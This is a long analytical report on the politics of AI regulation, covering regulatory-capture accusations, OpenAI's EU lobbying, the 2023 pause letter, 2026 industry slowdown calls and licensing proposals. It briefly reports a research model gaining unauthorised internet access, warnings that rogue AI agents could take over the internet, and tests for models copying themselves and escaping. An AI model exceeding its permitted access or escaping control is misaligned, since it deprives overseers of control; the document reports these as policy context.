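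Several features of AI make regulatory capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's advantage in knowledge over its regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not be corrupt. It also warns that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens, could try to use a central AI regulator for their own ends. The regulator could then protect these professions from AI instead of protecting the public from dangerous models.

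In late October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Ng had co-founded the research team Google Brain and, as Business Insider noted, had taught Altman at Stanford. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in the same interview he called proposals to require licences for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, but said he supported thoughtful regulation.

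In a post on 29 October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Futurism reported. He thought that if regulation wiped out open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms and, through them, people's "entire digital diet" (quoted by DailyAI). Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

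Ng and LeCun were talking about rules too strict for small developers, but TIME had already published evidence of lobbying for weaker rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. The draft placed the strictest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes.

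In the paper, OpenAI recommended dropping a proposed amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work. It recommended relying instead on a duty to label AI-generated content. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and placed a shorter list of duties on foundation models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, also a campaign group, summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate".

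The documents show what OpenAI wanted, but not whether its lobbying changed the law, since Google and Microsoft were making similar arguments. Most of the lobbying also came before Altman's 2023 appeals. OpenAI told TIME that it had answered a request from policymakers and that the draft had since changed substantially. But in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

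The two positions can be reconciled, because OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future systems while resisting them on products it already sold. Altman told Senator Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. Anyone who thinks the danger lies mainly in future models can hold this view honestly, but it is also the view that would burden the company least. Blumenthal said he had heard many industries support rules in general, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule on offer, though he thought the witnesses in front of him were sincere.

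### Replies to the charge

Altman had asked Congress to spare small companies, open-source projects and independent researchers, which a company would not do if its only aim was to burden small rivals. GeekWire reported his call for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". But the exemption might shrink, because Altman told Senator Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power was the easiest to use but might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. A developer could then end up above the threshold without having grown. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which would avoid this problem but would be harder to define.

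Many of the people who warned of catastrophe were not selling AI models. LeCun directed his post at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as The Decoder noted, and accused them of giving the companies' lobbyists ammunition, not of lobbying themselves. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", a term Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers. The bootleggers' support does not make the Baptists wrong, but it is a good reason to check who wrote the details of the law.

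Supporters and opponents of regulation also both had interests at stake. LeCun's employer, Meta, would have suffered from limits on publishing weights. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Star, observed that technology leaders called for regulation while lobbying hard for rules in their own favour, and that they wanted different rules. Altman told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can want a company to succeed without owning shares in it.

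Both sides had interests at stake, but a motive does not refute an argument. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not depend on who benefits from a law about it. Motives do matter when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as a dangerous test result that it will not publish. The best remedy is independent testing, which Altman and Marcus both supported.

### How industry influence works in practice

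*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives a more systematic account. It defines capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes both bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they helped to write.

Early in 2024, Kevin Wei interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence they mentioned most often:

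| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, measurements or standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicise only favourable ones |
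| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials through the press |

Agenda-setting can look like, and sometimes is, responsible behaviour. When companies published their own safety policies or made voluntary commitments at the White House, some of the experts worried that these would become the starting point for legislation. A company that drafts a standard first can leave out whatever it would find most expensive. Wei and his co-authors add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial.

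Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted this was happening. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The study therefore supports the concern raised by TIME's documents more than the one raised by Ng and LeCun. But the study is small and relies on expert opinion, and how often experts mention a channel does not show how well it works.

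Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on, and that companies sometimes make them for their own benefit. Industry had nevertheless hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), by contrast, describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

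One argument the experts heard from companies was that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China. In 2023, executives had presented the AI race as a reason for rules. Whether it is a reason for or against them depends on which competitor the speaker has in mind, because a US rule can restrain two American companies at once but not a Chinese one.

### From licences to "disastrous"

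In 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, which is a form of government approval in advance. His position had shifted by 8 May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing how harmful it would be for the United States to create a European-style system that required such approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still wanted federal rules, but light ones that would let companies move fast.

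The change was partly in emphasis. In 2023, Altman had already told Senator Welch that regulation might slow American industry and let China get ahead. A licence for a few extremely capable models is also narrower than the system Cruz described. But Altman did not use the opportunity to defend the narrower version. If the 2023 proposal depended on the danger of future models, the case for it should have become stronger as AI became much more capable.

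Hassabis also thought the race was getting worse. In an interview at a Paris summit in February 2025, he said that racing made AI harder to keep safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He also said that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and that such agreement was becoming harder to reach.

Critics also continued to accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. After Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, LeCun accused companies like it of using questionable studies to frighten people into restricting open models. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

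### The companies endorse a slower pace

In 2026, company leaders returned to the idea of strong oversight. In July, Hassabis called for an American-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,000 people working at leading AI companies signed a public letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time". CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* lists Amodei, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers among the signatories, and notes that slowing down conflicts with the companies' business goals.

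On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to pace the development of frontier models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, possibly within six months. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed his position. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

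Amodei's essay addressed both difficulties in the game. He asked the government for an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. This is a better explanation of why companies do not simply stop than any Altman gave in 2023. Amodei also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were then roughly four to ten months behind the closed frontier, depending on the test. If that gap is a fair measure of the lead, his limit allows a delay of only months.

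Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin slowing down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* that the company had started writing safety cases (evidence-based arguments that something is safe) before any training run likely to increase capability significantly. Its older policies had mainly covered the release of finished models. Altman also said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it.

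OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) records that the company did then pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman had told Hawley to expect this kind of pause. It is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can ever risk stopping alone. But the pause lasted 11 days and came only after a failure.

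On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. This is a serious problem for the proposal because an agreement in the repeated game holds only if each company can see whether the other is cheating.

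### Whether conduct matched words

OpenAI acted most consistently with its statements when the restraint was brief and under its own control. It tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release, paused when a model exceeded its limits, and gave up the chance to raise money from the public in 2026. OpenAI gave something up each time, so these steps are better evidence of its sincerity than any testimony.

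The companies' conduct matched their calls for regulation much less closely when a legislature proposed a specific duty. OpenAI asked for regulation in general but tried to keep its existing products out of the EU's high-risk category, and Altman rejected a requirement for advance approval two years after proposing one. He had reasons both times, and neither episode proves that his warnings were insincere. But waiting for the companies to support a particular binding rule would have delayed regulation for a long time. Even the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026 was voluntary.

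The companies' record therefore supports the claim that they would not restrain themselves enough, but not that they could not restrain themselves at all. It gives only limited support to the theory that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, since their documented lobbying in Europe was for weaker rules. The September endorsements are too recent to show whether companies will accept a long delay while a rival continues. OpenAI's 11-day pause did not test this, because it ended before a competitor could gain much from it.

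## The claim of an emergency and the demand for a pause

Calling AI an emergency goes further than saying governments should start work now. It means claiming that grave harm is near, that ordinary lawmaking is too slow to prevent it, and that exceptional measures such as a moratorium are therefore justified. Each claim needs its own evidence, because harm could be near and still leave time to pass a law, and exceptional measures might not help even if lawmaking is too slow. In 2023, several people proposed such measures, but not all of them argued that AI was an emergency.

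### The pause letter

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, dated its open letter eight days later. The Institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when the Institute asked them to sign.

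GPT-4 was the immediate trigger, but the Institute also cited OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of their computing power. The Institute replied, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing models and continue most other research. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check that developers followed them. The protocols had to ensure that any system that met them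 was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, and nobody knew how to meet it for a language model whose abilities its own developer could not list. Taken literally, it would have extended the pause well beyond six months.

More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September 2023, and the count stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Someone shared the letter on social media before the Institute was ready to publish it, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed.

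The letter's argument is milder than its demand. The Institute argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which is a reason for caution whether the danger is one year away or 30. It raised the loss of control over civilisation as a question and did not say that a catastrophe was near. A government-ordered halt is an emergency measure, but the letter never uses the word "emergency" and does little to show that there was one.

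### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority of the group did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

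The signatories mainly wanted to draw attention to the risks of AI. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that a thousand signatures would change nothing but that regulators could. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, believed the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Others wanted the public to notice. The signatories' worries included misinformation, scams, job losses and the concentration of power. A few feared human extinction, including the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

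The sample is small and includes only people who chose to reply. Struckman and Kupiec also say the letter had over 50,000 signatures, far more than the Institute's own count. But their interviewees read and approved how they were presented, so the paper is good evidence that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting a moratorium. A legislator could more safely have taken the signatures as support for regulation, since none of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market.

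### Yudkowsky, Hogarth and Guterres

Yudkowsky thought the Institute had asked for far too little. In his TIME article, he reasoned that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. By that estimate, about 30 years of work would remain after a six-month pause. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

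Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike drew the most attention. He also wrote that countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose that enforcing the halt adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war, and that such a war would be half as bad as extinction. The halt must then reduce the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, even before counting the lost benefits of AI. If extinction is almost certain without a halt, as Yudkowsky believes, a one in 30 chance of working is enough. At the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the halt would need a better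 than even chance of working. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even a perfect halt would not be worth the risk of war. A critic who thinks extinction is much less likely than Yudkowsky does can therefore accept most of his reasoning and still reject his proposal.

Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned shares in Anthropic, signed the pause letter. In April he published an essay in the Financial Times about the race towards what he called "God-like AI". It begins with a dinner at which he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth acknowledged that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

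He was more definite about timing, giving governments until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to computing hardware. Laboratories were waiting for new chips, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones. He also sketched a scheme called "the Island", under which experts could try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility disconnected from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the result until it was provably safe. This would be a lasting system of control, and he compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that several governments run together.

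António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, combined alarmed language with fairly ordinary proposals. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), delivered on 12 June, he called the alarm bells over generative AI "deafening" and said there was not a moment to lose. He was presenting plans for a voluntary code of conduct on online information, and he warned that AI must not distract from the damage digital platforms were already doing.

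Five weeks later, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) asked for "a sense of urgency". He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, but he did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

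| Appeal in 2023 | Is grave harm near? | Is ordinary lawmaking too slow? | Exceptional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Gives no date | Implied, since the halt comes before the rules | Halt of at least six months, by government order if necessary |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone will die if development continues | Yes, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake | Indefinite worldwide halt, with military enforcement |
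| Hogarth | Possibly, but the date is very uncertain | Perhaps, since governments have only until the end of 2023 | Ban on building God-like AI outside a secure facility |
| Guterres | Some harm is already here; catastrophe lies ahead at no stated date | No | None |

Yudkowsky described an emergency and proposed emergency measures. Guterres used the language of emergency in both speeches, warning the Security Council in July of possible "horrific levels of death and destruction", but proposed no emergency measures in either. Hogarth wrote of "deep fear" and warned that it might soon be too late, though much of what he proposed would have needed ordinary legislation.

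Ordinary diplomacy was slow. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials were calling on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Guterres had hoped states would have finished those talks by then. But this slowness is also a reason to doubt that states could quickly agree to halt AI.

### Whether anyone could check a pause

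Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected on practical grounds within a week. *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he did not understand who was supposed to stop, whether every country would agree, or why they should. He thought it better to identify the "tricky areas" of the technology. His questions were fair, though he was not a neutral observer, since Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

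Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reports that Altman agreed with parts of the letter but found it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he also said that OpenAI was not training a new version of GPT-4. An earlier draft of the letter had said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. This mistake is a stronger argument against the pause than Altman's remark about nuance, because it suggests that the Institute could not tell whether OpenAI was training a model, and so could not have verified a pause.

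In May, Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the statement, at 22 words, hardly had more nuance than the pause letter. He was not necessarily being inconsistent, because a statement of priorities can be vague, while a company has to know what an order to stop covers before it can obey it.

The Institute replied that training compute is a good measure of how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold. Only a few companies could then train such models, which would have made a pause easier to monitor. Guterres told the Security Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". That is true of a finished model, which is a set of files. Training one takes large numbers of chips in a data centre for weeks or months, which is much harder to hide. Inspectors would still have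 needed a legal right to enter the data centres and read the records. No such inspectors existed in March 2023, so nobody could yet have verified the pause that the Institute was asking laboratories to begin.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection, was the most hostile of the prominent critics. In September 2023, he called the proposed pause "anti-humanist" and said that governments should speed up AI to help with big social problems (Fortune (2023)). City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* reports his argument that bad actors would ignore a pause and leave the good ones behind. He also suspected that some of the pause's supporters wanted everyone else to slow down so that they themselves could speed up.

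This is the race problem again. In 2023, the Institute reasonably answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The evidence at the time mostly supported this, since competitors usually needed one to two years to match a new result. The answer was much weaker by 2026, when China's best models were only four to ten months behind. A six-month pause by American companies alone could then have erased most or all of their lead.

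A pause would also have affected competition between American companies. Anyone could have trained a model as powerful as GPT-4 but not a more powerful one, so OpenAI would have stayed at least tied for the lead for six months while still selling its product.

### What six months could achieve

The Institute conceded that its proposed reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would give companies time to coordinate and would strengthen the political will for regulation. Yudkowsky agreed about the difficulty but thought the halt should therefore be indefinite.

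Companies could have continued preparing for their next models during a pause in training. If they had kept buying chips and improving algorithms at the rates Amodei gave the Senate, their effective computing power would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.5 in six months, so the first training run after the pause could have been several times larger than the one it replaced. Regulators would have gained six months, but might then have faced a bigger jump in capability.

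The Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they might be hazardous. At Asilomar, scientists and government experts agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. This shows that researchers can stop, write rules and start again. But the biologists faced much less commercial pressure than AI companies did in 2023. The letter's other examples, such as human cloning, have the same weakness.

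Hoffman thought it was a mistake to want the safety measures first. According to Business Insider, he told an audience that people built cars before they knew about safety belts and crumple zones, and would still be travelling by horse and carriage if they had waited. The analogy works for harms that a society can survive and learn from, which is most of them, but not for a failure that kills everyone. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, made this distinction when he said that AI might lead to a future where "you only have one shot" at getting something right.

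Hoffman also argued that a slowdown would be less safe, because larger models "train to align better with human interests" (TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*). Larger models have often been better at following instructions. But scale alone had evidently not solved the problem of alignment by September 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them had gained access to the internet.

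### Emergency powers and false alarms

Emergency powers can outlast the reason for them. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. A moratorium on AI would let officials decide who may develop a very valuable technology, and both the officials and the companies protected by the moratorium might be reluctant to end it. President Biden's October 2023 order used emergency statutes to obtain information from companies, not to halt their work.

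One remedy is an expiry date, after which the halt ends unless the legislature votes to renew it. The Institute did not propose one, and asked for a halt of "at least" six months with no maximum. Anderljung and colleagues were more careful, since the restrictions they proposed for models with inconclusive safety tests could end after about a year.

If advocates declare an emergency and nothing happens, officials may ignore the next warning, which could be correct. The pause letter did not predict a disaster by any date, so the quiet months that followed did not refute it. Hogarth took a bigger risk by saying that the window for action would close at the end of 2023. Governments did not impose the controls he wanted, yet they still had important choices to make about frontier AI in 2026. Advocates who have to replace such a deadline with a later one will find it harder to persuade people.

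A warning can be justified even if the disaster never comes. Someone who correctly estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe will seem to have been wrong 95% of the time. There is also little sign that the 2023 letter exhausted public interest. A later appeal from the same Institute, for a ban on superintelligence, attracted over four times as many signatures, though this is weak evidence because a signature count leaves out people who have stopped listening to warnings.

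### After six months and after a year

The laboratories did not pause. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI did not plan to train GPT-5 soon, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Google was working on Gemini, which was expected to become the company's most powerful system later that year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

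The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected the views of prominent signatories that September. Marcus complained that there had been talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, was more pleased, as he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and found that the public shared them. The Institute pointed to congressional hearings, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and "emergency White House meetings". Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now" and wanted governments to have the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous development.

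A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He credited governments with a flurry of activity, including Biden's executive order and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act, but thought the technology had advanced faster.

The letter did not bring about the pause it called for. It was much more successful at drawing attention, which was what most of the interviewed signatories had wanted. The Institute could point to UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, which had used the letter to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. It is harder to say how much of the other activity the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried legislators without it.

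The record also counts against the idea that grave harm was only months away in March 2023. Anthropic did not add its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse until May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model needed them. By that measure, governments had a little over two years, which was a short time to pass a major law but enough if they started promptly. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2023, and a government that waited for the danger to become obvious would have used up most of that time.

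### Later demands for a halt

In May 2023, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a protest movement that calls for an international agency and a halt to training the most powerful general systems until developers can guarantee these systems are safe. A year later, its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries. The movement remained much smaller than the campaign that followed.

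In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which had 134,015 signatures by August 2026. It demands a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supports development and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

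This avoids choosing an arbitrary number of months, but makes it unclear whether the ban could ever end, since Hinton and LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years. A regulator would also have to decide which training runs might produce superintelligence, even though developers cannot reliably predict what their models will be able to do. The statement does not depend on an emergency, however, because governments could adopt such a ban by ordinary legislation or treaty while superintelligence is still some way off.

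Amodei came closer to claiming an emergency in his September 2026 essay, because he thought rogue AI agents might take over the internet within six months. The pause letter never gave so definite a date. Yet he wanted only a modest exception to ordinary law, an antitrust waiver. The six months end in March 2027, so it is too early to judge his warning.

### A company's pause and a state's moratorium

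OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 shows that a leading company can stop training when it decides to. Axios reported that OpenAI had already announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). After the September pause, OpenAI built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

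OpenAI's pause is good evidence that stopping is technically possible, but very weak evidence that a government could make everyone stop. OpenAI could act quickly because the decision was its own. It knew which models it was training and where, needed no new law, and could define the pause and end it as it liked. A government moratorium has to bind companies that do not want to stop, so it needs legal authority, a definition that companies cannot easily avoid, inspectors, penalties and a way to deal with developers abroad.

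On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, a Claims Journal report, names Public Citizen among the plaintiffs.

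The plaintiffs are seeking an exceptional remedy through an ordinary lawsuit. A judge would hear evidence from both sides, and the companies could appeal, so a lawsuit is less likely to lead to lasting emergency powers than a president's order. But litigation can take years, and an injunction against these companies would not stop a developer in China. The lawsuit also cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If such warnings can be used against them in court, executives will have a reason to stop giving them, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about models that nobody outside the companies can test.

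## Licensing and compute thresholds: how they would work and whether they could be enforced

Licensing is a milder measure than a moratorium. A developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model, but can get it by meeting the conditions. Altman could therefore reject the six-month pause and call for licensing at the same Senate hearing. For licensing to work, a regulator has to decide which models need a licence, find developers who have not applied for one, and judge whether applicants have made their models safe enough.

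### The proposals of 2023

Senator John Kennedy drew the most specific proposals from the witnesses on 16 May. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. He then asked which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman gave three:

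1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job.

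Altman (2023) was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. Registration is a much weaker requirement than licensing, because a company only has to tell the government what it is building and does not have to wait for approval. Altman also meant licensing to apply as AI approached AGI. When Senator Ossoff pressed him for capabilities that should trigger it, he suggested the power to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. GPT-4 could already write persuasive text, so the first example would have needed a careful definition to exclude existing models.

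Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international version of the idea. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes an authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release. Companies would start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Developers below a "significant capability threshold" would need neither licences nor audits.

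Microsoft published its own plan on 25 May, in Smith's *Governing AI* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted the government to license powerful models and the data centres that train and run them. AI companies would have to know who their customers were, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Marcus would have started regulation at the release of a product. Along with a safety review modelled on drug approval, he asked Kennedy for an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and for public funding for research on safer AI. To pass the review, a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would check it. One of his examples was Auto-GPT, which a programmer outside OpenAI had built with OpenAI's technology. Altman's scheme might have missed it, because building it didn't require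 training a new model.

IBM's rules for particular uses would have clearly defined the riskiest ones and required impact assessments for them. Montgomery added that existing regulators could act now, while waiting for a new agency might slow things down. Senator Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hawley's alternative, letting people sue, needed no new regulator.

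| Instrument | Advocate in 2023 | What brings a company under the rule | When the government or a court acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for powerful models | Altman, Microsoft | Building a model above a threshold | Before training or release |
| Safety review | Marcus | Releasing a product to very many people | Before release, with recalls later |
| Rules on uses | IBM | Using AI for a high-risk purpose | When the product reaches the public |
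| Liability | Hawley | Harming somebody | After the harm |
| International inspection | OpenAI | Building a system above a very high threshold | During development and release |

Lawsuits are a good remedy for false medical advice, where there is a victim, a provable loss and a company that can pay, but not for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Licensing makes sense only for a few very dangerous models and would be an excessive response to most bad advice.

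On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for a law that would create a licensing regime under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy (2023)). *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the body could audit companies that applied for licences and that people harmed by AI could sue. Hawley had therefore accepted a new regulator despite his worries about regulatory capture. Microsoft endorsed the framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*.

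The senators' licence would have covered far more than Altman's. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes their examples, which were general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A facial recognition system can be small, and a small one would fall below a threshold based on size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would first have to define what it was licensing.

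### From application to revocation

Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest account of how a licence might work, though they left open which agency should issue it. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. Put together, their proposals would take a company through roughly these steps:

1. **Applying to develop.** Before training starts, the company shows that it can protect the model from theft, that it keeps registers of risks and safety incidents, and that it has assessed the risks of the planned training run.
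2. **Training.** The company saves copies of the half-trained model and tests them, because training can take months and a dangerous ability may appear midway.
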